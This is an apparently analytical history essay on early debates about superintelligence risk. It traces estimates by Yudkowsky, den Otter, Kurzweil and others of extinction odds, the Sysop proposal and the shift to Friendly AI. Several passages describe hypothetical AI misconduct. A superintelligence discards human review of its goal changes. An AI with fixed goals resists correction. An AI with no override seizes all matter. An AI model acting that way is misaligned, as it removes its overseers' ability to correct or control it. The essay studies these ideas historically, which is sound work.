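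Yudkowsky replied the same day. He gave the Mars plan a probability of "effectively zero" and argued that den Otter's wish to be choosy made no sense even for a selfish person. He reasoned that if AI Powers are hostile, Powers that began as humans will almost certainly be hostile too. Only the first human to become a Power would then win, so everyone would have a reason to sabotage everyone else. He put a person's chance of being first at nominally one in six billion, and no better than one in a hundred even for someone very well placed. Even the winner might become a Power with nothing recognisably human left in it. If AI Powers are friendly, he argued, they will upgrade everybody gently and nobody needs to win a race.

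Yudkowsky argued that every year of delay added to the risk of a deadly war. He concluded that it was best to create an AI Power as fast as possible, "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence".

"Almost regardless" covers odds much worse than a coinflip. If AI were hostile nine times in ten, building it would still give you a 10% chance, against 1% at the very best for becoming the lone human Power. The argument works well as an answer to den Otter's ambition.

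But most people do not want to become a Power. They would compare having AI with not having it, so the argument for them depends entirely on how bad a future without AI would be. Yudkowsky put the chance of a world with neither Powers nor devouring nanomachines "as close to zero as makes no difference". If humanity has a 6% chance of surviving without timely AI, an AI with a 10% chance of being friendly improves the odds, but if humanity has a 60% chance, even an AI with a 50% chance of being friendly makes them worse.

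Billy Brown, another list member, disputed this premise the next day. Brown gave humanity "a very good chance" of surviving the new technologies without an early seed AI, because they would arrive in an order people could cope with and Powers would emerge too gradually for any one to become invincible. Brown still favoured speed, because people die every day while they wait for practical immortality and because the Singularity itself seemed to hold little danger. Brown thought an AI that could improve itself very quickly would soon move on to technologies so exotic that it would hardly care about its supply of atoms. If improvement turned out to be harder, there would be a society of enhanced minds with no single ruler.

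Brown and Yudkowsky therefore recommended the same policy from nearly opposite estimates. Someone who shared Brown's optimism about life without AI and Yudkowsky's roughly even odds on AI should instead wait. Den Otter came fairly close to holding both views. Brown's reassurance is weak, since an AI might use up the atoms people live on early on, before it had anything more exotic to work with.

Burkhead complained more broadly that the whole discussion of dates for nanowar and seed AI was as out of touch with reality as Scientology. Yudkowsky answered that there was obviously a 1% chance of the Earth being destroyed, "So why not a 10% chance, or a 70% chance, or a 95% chance?" He added that no "mysterious protective field" keeps people safe from their own mistakes. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks disaster is impossible, but it gives no reason to prefer 70% to 10%, and the case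 for hurrying depends on the higher figure.

The argument resumed in January 2000, when den Otter proposed that, without hard data, people should put the risk of extinction by AI at 50%. "That's good enough for me!" Yudkowsky replied, and asked what had changed den Otter's mind. He then explained why he was still excited about AI. He argued that without Powers, nanowar would wipe people out. Uploading needed more advanced nanotechnology than weapons did, so the weapons would come first, while AI could run on IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer. He also had a new argument against wanting to be the first Power. If becoming one might destroy your concern for other people, it might just as easily destroy your concern for yourself.

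Den Otter remained unconvinced, saying that 50% was a conservative figure for the sake of discussion and that the real chance of being killed was "much greater". An AI might also spare people and later torture them, or leave them stranded forever in a backwater simulation, so a 50% chance of survival might mean a 25% chance of paradise. Den Otter added that years or decades could pass between the invention of nanoweapons and their use in a full-scale war. This was a good point, because Yudkowsky's deadline was the invention of the weapons. If the war came twenty years later, AI could arrive on its natural schedule and still be in time.

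### Why more care did not seem to improve the odds

Yudkowsky did not think that slowing down to improve the odds would help much, because he doubted that a designer's choices would bind a superintelligence. In March 1999 he quoted from draft instructions that told an AI to keep certain precautions for as long as it could, such as having a human review any change to its goals. He thought these precautions would hold while the AI was fallible. But each rested on a justification, and a superintelligence would see that the justification no longer applied to it. Similarly, he said nothing could induce him to use humanity for "spare atoms", but he thought a superintelligent version of him might decide otherwise.

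A year later he and den Otter still agreed that, in Yudkowsky's words, "AI motivations are a coinflip". They thought that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code, and that nobody knew whether such minds acquire motivations of their own. If they did, perhaps because there was an objective morality for them to discover, the designers could not change the result. If they didn't, the AI would carry on with whatever sensible instructions it started with. Another ten years of careful work would make little difference in either case, so hurrying would not worsen the odds.

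This leaves out the possibility that an AI's goals depend on its design and that the design is very hard to get right, in which case haste makes a bad outcome more likely. Yudkowsky partly conceded this on 26 March 2000, when he wrote that a badly designed goal system might go wrong, that this was something he controlled, and that he did not know whether he could sit down and write a robust one. He expected to understand the problem once people could build an AI somewhat below human level.

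Yudkowsky later rejected the whole outlook, and in December 2004 he wrote of having been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. That is a stronger belief than his posts of 1999 and 2000 express, since they treated the outcome as a coinflip.

### 30% against 0.1%

On 12 March 2000, Yudkowsky reopened the debate in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000) with a proposal designed to suit den Otter. The Sysop's builders would give it instructions to follow "for lack of anything better to do". The Sysop would let den Otter upload and become as intelligent as he liked, and would prevent him only from harming others. Yudkowsky thought a seed AI with such instructions was a realistic possibility before 2015, but didn't think the same of uploading a thousand people at once by then.

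Den Otter called superhuman AI "Russian roulette" and said he would switch one on only in desperation, for instance if self-replicating machines were already consuming the planet. He argued that people on the mailing list would be outraged if a government proposed to put a chip in everyone's head that stopped them harming each other, and asked why they would accept the same thing from an AI. He also asked who would monitor the Sysop, the proposed AI that would prevent such harm.

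In effect, nobody would be able to overrule the AI, which Yudkowsky called the Sysop. He had considered a programmer override, but thought the social anxiety it would cause was worse than the danger of doing without one. He trusted an AI more than a government because people, unlike an AI, evolved to be corruptible. If the Sysop did not turn on people in the first few hours, he wrote, they would be "safe forever".

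On 14 March Yudkowsky put the probability of a Sysop working at 30% or more, and the probability of uploading working for any given person without a Sysop at 0.1% or less, even once the technology existed. He compared the choice to two boxes, one offering a 30% chance of survival and the other 0.1%, and said there was no need to look inside them because "you just need to know the numbers."

Den Otter asked where the numbers came from. Yudkowsky answered the next day that he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air". The 0.1% came from a scenario in which a thousand people upload and fight until one is left, so each has one chance in a thousand. Den Otter replied that a figure from thin air "could be really anything", including less than 0.1%.

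Yudkowsky then withdrew the 30% and defended a range, saying that anything below 10% or above 70% would be unjustifiable. He argued that the future was too unknowable to justify more than 70%, and that the absence of visible alien civilisations also counted against a higher figure. Two obstacles could defeat a Sysop. Any advanced mind might be bound to adopt hostile goals, or it might be impossible to give an AI stable goals at all. To justify a figure below 10%, he argued, a critic would have to assign a probability above 90% to one of these obstacles, or to their product, and nobody knew enough to do that.

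The relevant quantity is the chance of escaping both obstacles, not the product of their probabilities. If each obstacle is 70% likely and they are independent, the chance of escaping both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. A critic can therefore go below his limit without being nearly certain of either obstacle. A third independent obstacle, also 70% likely, would lower the chance below 3%.

Even so, large errors in the two numbers do not by themselves reverse the comparison. At 30% against 0.1%, the Sysop is ahead by 300 to 1. If Yudkowsky was ten times too hopeful about the Sysop and ten times too gloomy about uploading, the figures become 3% and 1%, and the Sysop is still ahead by 3 to 1. In *The Plan to Singularity* he wrote that he never did the full arithmetic, because getting the relative sizes right to within a factor of ten was enough for clear advice. If small changes in the model changed the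 advice, he wrote, this was the wrong method for the decision.

The weakest part of the 0.1% estimate is its assumption that only one upload can survive. Den Otter disputed this on 24 March. He accepted 10% to 70% as reasonable, if somewhat optimistic, for the Sysop, but thought uploads would have about the same odds because they could deter one another, as the nuclear powers had. "If MAD can even work for tribes of highly irrational monkeys", he wrote, it should work for highly rational Powers. Even if the truce failed, he argued, each upload would still have one chance in a thousand, and he would rather fight a thousand equals than one vastly superior Power.

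If the chance of a lasting truce is d, each person's chance of survival is d + (1 − d) ÷ 1000. When d is 10%, that is about 10%, a hundred times Yudkowsky's figure. When d is 30%, uploading offers about the same chance of survival as the Sysop, and the Sysop's 300-to-1 advantage disappears. The Sysop is therefore still the better choice if both estimates are off by a factor of ten, but not if there is a moderate chance that den Otter was right about deterrence.

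Yudkowsky had two good replies. First, he thought upgrading a mind is a runaway process, so uploads would never stay level. The first one able to rewrite its own source code would win, and would probably build a Sysop at once to stop anyone else from building one. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, worked between states that could not pull hopelessly far ahead of each other within hours. Second, he pointed out that uploading is dangerous. Some people with damage to the right side of the brain cannot move an arm and sincerely deny that anything is wrong. A faulty upload might be equally unaware of its faults, so it might be safer to let a Sysop do the upgrading.

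His other argument against deterrence undermines his 0.1% figure for the uploads' chance of survival. He had told den Otter that a thousand uploads would need a peace treaty, because owning the whole solar system is not a thousand times as much fun as owning a thousandth of it. The sensible treaty would be a Sysop they built together. But if uploads would build a Sysop anyway, their chance of survival is roughly the chance that they agree in time and that the Sysop works. The two plans then have much the same outcome, and the main difference between them is how long people have to wait.

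The dispute therefore depends on nanotechnology. If humanity has only a 6% chance of surviving without timely AI, even a guaranteed truce among uploads in 2040 gives den Otter at most a 6% chance, because he probably won't live to see it. If nanotechnology is slow to arrive or easy to live with, waiting does little harm and might produce a better AI. Den Otter made almost the same point when he wrote that Yudkowsky's approach made sense "as a last desperate effort of a dying race" if nanotechnology was easy to build and quickly became uncontrollable, and if AI was much easier than upgrading people. Yudkowsky replied that he thought this was the situation, though he admitted that his particular scenario was "not beyond reasonable doubt".

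## What turned Yudkowsky to Friendly AI, and how did the estimate change?

Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans as it improves itself. He began turning to it in 2000, when he started to accept that a superintelligence might find no objective morality to follow, and he worked on goals that programmers could give it in that case. In late 2002, by his later dating, he concluded that an AI steers the world towards whatever goal it has, and that a design without the right goals would kill everyone. His estimate of the chance of disaster rose from even odds to near certainty, unless somebody first worked out how to get the goals right.

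Much of the evidence for why Yudkowsky turned to Friendly AI comes from autobiographical posts he wrote in 2008, which conflict in places with what he wrote when he made the change.

### An argument in which the danger cancelled out

In 1997 Yudkowsky believed that any superintelligence would do what is right, and he devised an argument for building one that was meant to hold whatever the facts turned out to be. He reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same, so that possibility makes no difference to any decision and people should act as if life has a meaning. Philosophers had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, so he concluded that people needed a superintelligence to find it.

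Let p be the chance that life has a meaning, and V(a) the value of an action a if it does. The expected value of the action is then:

p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0

The second term is zero for every action, so the best action is the same whether p is 90% or 1%. The argument was also an answer to the objection that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Either wiping out humanity was the right thing to do, or nothing was right, in which case there was no reason not to build the machine.

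By 2008 Yudkowsky thought the argument had more flaws than he could count. The worst was that he had assumed, without noticing, that what people mean by "right" is a piece of logic able to compel every possible mind. Even if no such logic exists, it doesn't follow that all outcomes are equally good. People would still prefer to live, so the second term is not the same for every action.

The argument helps explain why the odds of extinction had so little effect on his plans. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the Extropians that he had once been sure the Powers would be ethical and that he would therefore survive. He was still sure they would be ethical, but now thought they might take people apart for spare atoms out of "simple efficiency". He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity would hardly change if the probabilities varied "between 0% and 90%". He thought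 humanity was certain to die out eventually, and asked whether it was so horrible "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater".

By March 1999, when Yudkowsky called the Powers' treatment of people a coinflip, he was considering two views of what would decide it. He wrote that month that with enough superintelligence he and another list member would reach "the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with". In the same post he suggested that even mature Powers might depend on their starting conditions, which would give programmers some influence over the outcome.

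### A fallback in case there was nothing to discover

*That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) traces the start of Friendly AI to 2000, when Yudkowsky asked himself whether some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. He thought Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, would probably prefer to stay alive. At first Yudkowsky reasoned that if nothing is right, then respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But people who cared about this case would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that protected them, and he could not bear the idea of people fighting over the Singularity. He also felt that someone who helps you out of altruism should not have cause to regret it. He therefore began working out how to write a fallback morality into an AI.

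The fallback replaces the zero in the formula with F(a), the value people would put on an action's results if there were no objective morality:

p × V(a) + (1 − p) × F(a)

If p is 90%, the fallback matters only one time in ten, as insurance, but if p is 10%, it matters nine times in ten. Yudkowsky recalled in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008) that having a fallback let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and then a 20% chance, without giving up his whole outlook at once.

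Den Otter may have done more to prompt the question than this account suggests. Yudkowsky had already offered den Otter an AI with fallback instructions in March 2000, four months before he and the Atkinses founded the institute.

In January 2000, Yudkowsky gave a 50% chance that either the Powers would be nice or there was no objective morality and they would be "freely programmable", according to a passage quoted in another list member's reply. He counted programmable Powers as good news because the alternative was Powers that discovered a hostile morality and that no programmer could influence. Doubting objective morality should therefore have made him more hopeful at first. Three years later, he thought programmable AI would kill everyone, because he had come to believe that programmers did not know what to write.

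The institute was still optimistic in October 2000. On its web page introducing the Singularity, it answered the question "Will transhumans be friendly to humanity?" with "Yes" for its own proposed AI design. Its staff added that they would not have an institute if they believed otherwise. They expected their AI to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Seven months earlier, Yudkowsky had said that putting the chance of a working Sysop above 70% was unjustifiable. He could have held both views honestly, since a person who thinks something 60% likely can answer "yes" when asked whether it will happen. But the founders' willingness to start an institute was not evidence that the design would work. The answer also covered only their own design, not what would happen if somebody else built the first superintelligence.

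### The odds in *Creating Friendly AI*

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) discussed the fallback at book length. Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI that would keep its good goals by choice, because he thought no rule could hold an AI that had stopped wanting to be friendly. His example was Gandhi, who was free to become evil but had no reason to, since it would have been wrong by his own philosophy. Programmers were nearly certain to make mistakes, he argued, so the AI should treat its goals as uncertain and what its programmers told it as evidence about those goals. It could then correct its programmers' errors, whereas an AI that took its goals to be correct by definition would have a motive to resist correction.

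Yudkowsky planned for the worst case, as an engineer does. He wrote that someone forecasting a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, while someone designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. By the same reasoning, an AI's designer should assume that it might become superintelligent within weeks or hours, control its own nanotechnology, and leave no chance to repair a fatal error in the first version. He also thought an extremely fast takeoff was the most likely case.

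In the policy chapter and the list of frequent questions, where he discussed the danger most directly, Yudkowsky gave no probability of his own that AI would kill everyone. He borrowed a ranking from Bostrom, who had listed eleven "Bangs", sudden disasters that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life, in order of probability. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth. We can infer very little about its probability from that rank, because the fourth most likely disaster could have a 15% or a 0.1% chance.

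The percentages in these parts of the book are illustrations. In one, people can either accept a 20% risk of extinction or try to avoid all risk. The attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 95% chance of leaving them with a 90% risk, so their overall risk is about 86%. Yudkowsky feared that people would choose the attempt anyway, because they find every risk of extinction equally unacceptable. In an earlier chapter, he wrote that on strict arithmetic a 0.1% chance of superhuman AI should count for as much as the certainty of an AI that controls traffic, since the first affects billions of people and the second a few million. He did not endorse the exact arithmetic, but he took it to show that the stakes matter as well as the probabilities.

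Yudkowsky called nanotechnology the "deadline" for AI, and thought that trying very hard to build Friendly AI was safer than any alternative, including waiting. He thought builders could even launch a less than ideal AI if further work would reduce the danger only slightly compared with the risk of catastrophe in the meantime. Under this rule, they should launch if, for example, another year's work would cut the chance of failure from 20% to 18% but there was a 5% chance of nanowar during that year.

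Yudkowsky expected that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as building the rest of it, and he hoped to look back and say "we never came close to losing". He was more worried about what would happen as computers improved, which gave him another reason to hurry. Faster computers make AI easier to build but don't obviously make it easier to build a friendly one, so people would eventually be able to build an AI without knowing how to make it friendly. If computing power became very abundant, he thought humanity might survive if there were ten leading projects, but not a hundred, because a single project that skipped the work on friendliness would finish first.

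He was also reassured by the thought that an AI has only the goals its builders give it. When people asked whether AIs would pursue their own goals, he replied, "What goals? Where would these goals come from?" He argued that selfishness evolved in humans and does not appear in source code by itself. This is a good answer to someone who fears a revolt, but it doesn't address the danger of an AI that pursues a given goal too single-mindedly. Yudkowsky knew of that danger, and his glossary has an entry for the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", an idea he recalled hearing from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In this scenario, people ask an AI to solve a famous mathematical problem, and the AI kills everyone by turning the whole solar system into computers to work on the problem. In 2001 he treated this as one of several failures that a good design should prevent.

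### Intelligence as steering

In 2002 Yudkowsky posted a paper on the structure of general intelligence, and a reader, Emil Gilliam, remarked that Yudkowsky's plan for an AI looked rather like his account of the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that people would probably find a completely alien design too hard to build, because they would not understand it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he called this reply an excuse and said that a science-fiction story he never finished had finally ended his attachment to humanlike designs.

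In the story, a physical effect with no mind behind it restricted what could happen. If the effect forced an event to happen, it also forced the chain of events that led there. Until then Yudkowsky had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and thought of them as opposites because only human intelligence looks ahead. With a third example, he had to ask what all three had in common. He decided that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible", and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

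This definition does not require an AI to want anything. It is easy to imagine an AI that wants things having second thoughts, or realising that its programmers meant something else. It is much harder to imagine the effect in the story doing so. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a mechanism that uses a model to predict the result of each possible action, scores the results with a utility function, and takes the action with the best score. A better model helps the AI get high scores, but it does not change which results score highly.

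This undermines the belief that every superintelligence must do what is right. Reversing the sign of all of a superintelligence's scores would produce a machine that is just as intelligent but does the opposite. If both machines are possible, no morality compels every intelligent mind.

Even a sufficiently intelligent machine would judge any rewrite of its own scores by the scores it already has. It would usually reject a rewrite that led it to pursue something else, contrary to what a believer in objective morality might argue. Yudkowsky used this same Gandhi argument in 2001 to show that a friendly AI would stay friendly, but it equally implies that an AI with terrible goals would keep them.

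### The 1997 design

Yudkowsky then looked back at the AI he had designed in 1997. He concluded that, if the design was coherent enough to do anything, the AI would have turned everything it could ever reach into "generic tools", which he described as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He did not spell out the steps in 2008, but they can be reconstructed from the argument about the meaning of life:

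1. The AI starts without a definite goal. It assumes that life has some meaning, which it has to discover and then serve.
2. More computers and more energy would help with almost any meaning it might discover, so the AI values them before it knows what they are for.
3. The AI could make computers out of the Earth and the people on it. Nothing in its design counts against this, because it does not yet know whether people matter.
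4. If there is no meaning to discover, the search never ends, and the AI goes on making tools.

The AI in this story kills everyone because its designer gave it no goal and expected it to be intelligent enough to find one. Nobody makes it hostile, and it never misunderstands an instruction.

The example also made extinction look worse. In 1998 Yudkowsky could contemplate the death of humanity because he expected "something greater" to follow, but in the example all that follows is a solar system full of unused computers. In 2008 he wrote that he had never quite admitted to himself that the 1997 design would "pointlessly wipe out the human species".

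### From an even bet to disaster by default

Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate was a coinflip because he had no theory of what would determine an AI's behaviour. In December 2004 he told the SL4 list that he used to say any superhuman intelligence was beyond human prediction, "but that was when intelligence was a sacred mystery to me." He now thought he could predict that if people built AI without solving the problem of its goals, it would "Turn the solar system into paperclips." Getting it to do something for people, he said, would take "a little more work".

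In Yudkowsky's new estimate, everyone would almost certainly die if somebody built a self-improving AI without knowing how to give it the right goals. Humanity's overall chance depended on whether somebody solved that problem before somebody else built an AI without solving it. Yudkowsky put no figure on that chance in the 2004 post. But he now thought that building a friendly AI was harder than building an AI, because the builders of a friendly one could use only methods they fully understood, whereas others could try anything that looked promising.

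In the same post, he warned against counting one doubt several times, using the example of a biased coin. Suppose there is an even chance (a figure added here for illustration) that the coin is biased to land heads 90% of the time, and otherwise it is fair. The chance of three heads in a row is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.5³, or about 43%. Someone who multiplies by the 50% chance of bias at every toss, and ignores the possibility that the coin is fair, gets (0.5 × 0.9)³, or about 9%. Yudkowsky thought people made the same mistake about AI when they discounted every consequence of superhuman AI because it might never exist. He wanted them to allow for that doubt once and then plan for the case in which it does exist.

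Even if an AI's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, disaster isn't necessarily likely. Bostrom accepted this separation of intelligence and goals in 1998 but still expected a superintelligence to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. Yudkowsky added a second premise, that only a tiny fraction of possible designs lead to a future with people in it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he complained that AI builders answered this by asking how he could be so sure they would not win the lottery. The lottery comparison is imperfect, because programmers are at least trying to find one of those designs rather than picking at random.

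How much trying helps depends on how many things the programmers must get right and how many of their mistakes the AI corrects. Suppose, for illustration, that they must get twenty independent things right and have a 90% chance with each. Their chance of getting them all right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the AI corrects 95% of their mistakes, the chance that any one thing goes wrong falls to 0.5%, and the chance of overall success rises to about 90%. The 2001 design relied on this kind of self-correction. But the programmers must also get the self-correction right, and an AI that is certain of the wrong goals has no reason to accept correction. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a strong reason to expect failure when people give no thought to an AI's goals, but a weaker one when they are careful.

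Under the new odds, hurrying to build AI made humanity less likely to survive. On the figures reconstructed from Yudkowsky's posts of March 1999, making timely AI 20 percentage points more likely improved humanity's chances of survival by about 9 points. If an AI built in a hurry has only a 1% chance of being friendly, and humanity has a 6% chance of surviving without timely AI, the same 20-point increase lowers the chances of survival by about 1 point. Yudkowsky concluded that he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code, and he thought he lost a good deal of status among AI researchers by doing so.

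He also regained interest in human intelligence enhancement, a route he had rejected in 1999 because he was in too much of a hurry. On 9 December 2002, close to the date he later gave for his change of mind, he wrote that he would like to see research organisations pursue it, and he offered his ideas to anyone with at least $100 million a year to spend.

He also changed his standard for an acceptable plan. In 2001 he had defended Friendly AI as safer than the alternatives, but in 2004 he wrote, "Being the best counts for absolutely nothing; you have to be adequate". Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to the new strategy in a comment on the 2008 post. Legg thought solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that there is no point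 in reaching a bad outcome sooner.

Both were right on their own assumptions. For example, a careful group with an 80% chance of making its AI safe and a 10% chance of finishing first has an 8% chance of producing a safe first AI. A hasty group with a 20% chance of safety and a 50% chance of finishing first has a 10% chance. But if haste leaves only a 1% chance of safety, the hasty group's chance falls to 0.5%. Yudkowsky's new strategy therefore depended on disaster being nearly certain by default, just as his old one had depended on the threat of nanowar.

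### Memory against the archive

In the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky made his younger self sound more confident that AI was safe than he sounds in the archive.

| Period | What Yudkowsky recalled in 2008 | What he wrote at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | Any superintelligence would do what is right | Still sure in September 1998 that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure they would spare people |
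| 1999 | Progress towards superintelligence carried no danger | The Powers' treatment of people was a coinflip |
| 2001 | Life was unlikely to be meaningless | Objective morality was "probably nonexistent" |
| 2001–02 | He first understood optimization in full generality in about 2002 | In June 2001, he defined goal-oriented behaviour as steering the world towards "a more compact volume" of possible states |

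Poor memory explains some of this discrepancy. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he could not stand to read his old writing, that people who had been present had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events and even the years. His homepage advised readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. But the discrepancy predates the 2008 posts, because he was already recalling his mistake about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences in 2004. He explained that adults had told him throughout his childhood that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and arguing against it left him prone to the opposite mistake about AIs.

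He may also have used "benevolence" to mean doing what is right, which in 1998 he did not think guaranteed human survival. If he was certain that the Powers would be ethical but unsure whether ethics required them to spare people, he could believe they would inevitably be benevolent and still call survival a coinflip. This reading removes much of the conflict with the 2004 recollection, but it does not explain the 2008 claim that he had assumed AI could not be dangerous.

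Yudkowsky explained that he had stated the risk without feeling it, comparing himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but doesn't wear a seat belt. Even after he took up Friendly AI, he wrote, he "didn't emotionally believe in the possibility of failure". In a 1998 post, he was indifferent to probabilities anywhere from 0% to 90%, which supports his explanation, since it is easy to state a risk calmly when no decision depends on it. But he also wrote in that post that he was willing to accept "a painful death" for himself, those he loved and the whole human race. This suggests that he had not overlooked the possibility, although it may have been partly bravado.

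Yudkowsky also meant the 2008 posts to teach a lesson. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, in the collection Yudkowsky (2017), introduces them as an illustration of "the dynamics of irrational belief", and that lesson is clearer if his younger self was simply wrong. The 1999 posts are therefore better evidence of what he thought the odds were, and 50% should stand as his estimate for that year. The 2008 posts are more useful for explaining why a 50% chance of death did not slow him down.

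They may also be roughly right about when he changed his mind. The 2001 definition shows that he had the idea of steering before 2002, but he had not yet concluded that a machine steering toward a badly chosen goal would kill everyone. In June 2001 he still expected friendliness to be a small part of the work. By December 2004 he expected such a machine to turn the world into something worthless, such as paperclips. A change in late 2002 is consistent with these records.

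## How much lower was Kurzweil's estimate of the danger?

Kurzweil's estimate of the overall danger was at least 20 percentage points lower than Yudkowsky's. In 1999 he gave a planet in the Earth's position better than even odds of surviving its new technologies, which puts the risk below 50%. Yudkowsky put it at 70% or more the same year. Kurzweil gave no figure for AI alone, so the two can't be compared on that, though Yudkowsky called AI's treatment of people a coinflip. In 2005 Kurzweil ranked AI as the most dangerous of the new technologies. He was optimistic mainly because he expected people to merge with their machines.

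### What "better than even" covered

The estimate comes from the epilogue of Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought it to a much larger audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalled that he met Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998 and read part of the book before publication. He felt sure that Kurzweil was "understating the probability of a bad outcome".

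Later in the essay, Joy cited two estimates of the combined risk of extinction from nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. The philosopher John Leslie had put it at 30% or more. Kurzweil believed that people had "a better than even chance of making it through", but added that he had "always been accused of being an optimist".

Joy copied the words correctly, but Kurzweil had written them about any planet "approaching its pivotal century of computational growth", with the Earth as his example. By "making it through" he meant reaching the point where a species merges with its computers. He listed several things that could prevent this:

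- nuclear war
- nanobots, or microscopic robots, that go on copying themselves because of an error or sabotage, which he thought particularly likely
- larger self-copying robots that harm their makers through "evil design or programming error"
- software viruses, once people have replaced parts of their brains with computers
- engineered diseases

Only the larger robots come close to hostile AI, and Kurzweil worried about them because they multiply. He did not list a superintelligence that outwits people, or the slow route that had troubled Joy most, in which people become so dependent on machines' decisions that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Yet Kurzweil's own book quotes that description, which was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

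Kurzweil's phrase therefore limits the total risk but doesn't specify AI's share. If the total was 40%, AI's part of that could be 4 percentage points or 36. The phrase also doesn't show that he was more hopeful than Leslie, since both statements are true if the risk is between 30% and 50%.

Kurzweil's question also differed slightly from Joy's. Kurzweil would count a nuclear war that ended industrial civilisation but left survivors as a failure, because it would prevent the merger, even though humanity would not be extinct. He counted a complete merger as success. In his imagined 2099, people who exist as software vastly outnumber those who still think with neurons, and a law protects the minority. Joy thought that if people downloaded themselves into machines, "our humanity may well be lost", so he might have called the same future a failure.

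The successful future also includes some narrow escapes. Molly, a character who talks to Kurzweil from 2099, tells him that people struggled with self-copying nanobots for several decades. She also says that the Web, where most people live by then, once lost 90% of its capacity and that nobody ever explained why.

Kurzweil did not say how he arrived at "better than even", and the estimate is hard to reconcile with what he wrote about other planets in the same epilogue. He supposed, as an example, that one star in a million has a planet with life, which would give 100,000 such planets in our galaxy. He thought that life, once started, would inevitably produce a species with technology. If more than half of those species survive, the galaxy should eventually contain over 50,000 civilisations that have merged with their machines. Nobody has seen any sign of these civilisations, although he expected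 intelligence to become powerful enough to decide the fate of the universe.

Vinge and Yudkowsky took this silence as a reason for pessimism. Kurzweil suggested that visiting spacecraft would be smaller than a grain of sand. That would explain why we might overlook visitors, but not why we see no large-scale engineering among the stars. Life may be much rarer than in his example, in which case we can infer little about the odds from the silence.

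### The danger with no later technology to contain it

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence within 25 years and then far surpass it. He devoted a long chapter to the dangers Joy had raised, which he expected to arrive in order, starting with engineered viruses. Medical nanobots would end that threat in the 2020s. Nanobots were a greater danger, but strong AI, his term for AI at or above the human level, would eventually provide the defence against them. He wrote that "unfriendly" AI would be "an even more compelling existential risk", and he named no later technology that would contain it.

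Kurzweil estimated how quickly nanobots could consume all life on Earth. He put the number of carbon atoms in living things at about 10⁴⁵ and the number needed for each nanobot at about 10⁶, so the nanobots would have to make 10³⁹ copies. That would take about 130 doublings, or three and a half hours at 100 seconds each, although in practice the nanobots would need weeks to spread around the globe. Attackers could avoid this delay by first spreading the nanobots thinly, so that they used only one carbon atom in every 10¹⁵. The nanobots could then consume the rest in 50 more doublings, which would take about ninety minutes.

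Kurzweil made no similar calculation for AI. When the book came out, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005) that it was "puzzling" that the main section on dangers described scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI.

The probabilities in the chapter come from other people and concern nuclear war. Kurzweil reported that President Kennedy put the chance of all-out war during the Cuban missile crisis at between 33% and 50%, and that the mathematician John von Neumann had earlier put the chance of nuclear Armageddon at close to 100%. He then asked what informed observer of the 1960s would have predicted forty years without a nuclear attack. Those forty years are good evidence against von Neumann's estimate but very weak evidence against Kennedy's, which left a 50% to 67% chance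 of avoiding war. Someone who puts the chance of disaster from AI at 40% need not change that estimate because the Cold War ended without a nuclear attack.

In a passage on AI that Hibbard quotes, Kurzweil conceded that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area", because a greater intelligence will always find a way around the measures of a lesser one. He proposed a programme of research, monitoring and guidelines against engineered viruses and nanobots, and had asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year. His proposal for AI, which he admitted was vague, was that people foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity in their own society, so that the machines would reflect those values.

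### "It will be us"

In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil, but the two men disagreed about the danger. Both expected machines to far surpass people, and both thought nobody yet knew how to guarantee that the machines would behave well. Yudkowsky had by then concluded that disaster was nearly certain unless somebody solved that problem. Kurzweil thought a good outcome was likely even without a complete solution, because of the way AI was developing.

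His main reason was that he expected people to merge with AI. It would be "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains", so "it will reflect our values because it will be us". He thought people would first put small machines in their bodies to treat disease, then others to improve memory and thinking, and that each step would be useful enough to make the next one attractive. Humanity would never confront a separate race of machines. The computer designer Danny Hillis gave Joy a similar answer over dinner, saying that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

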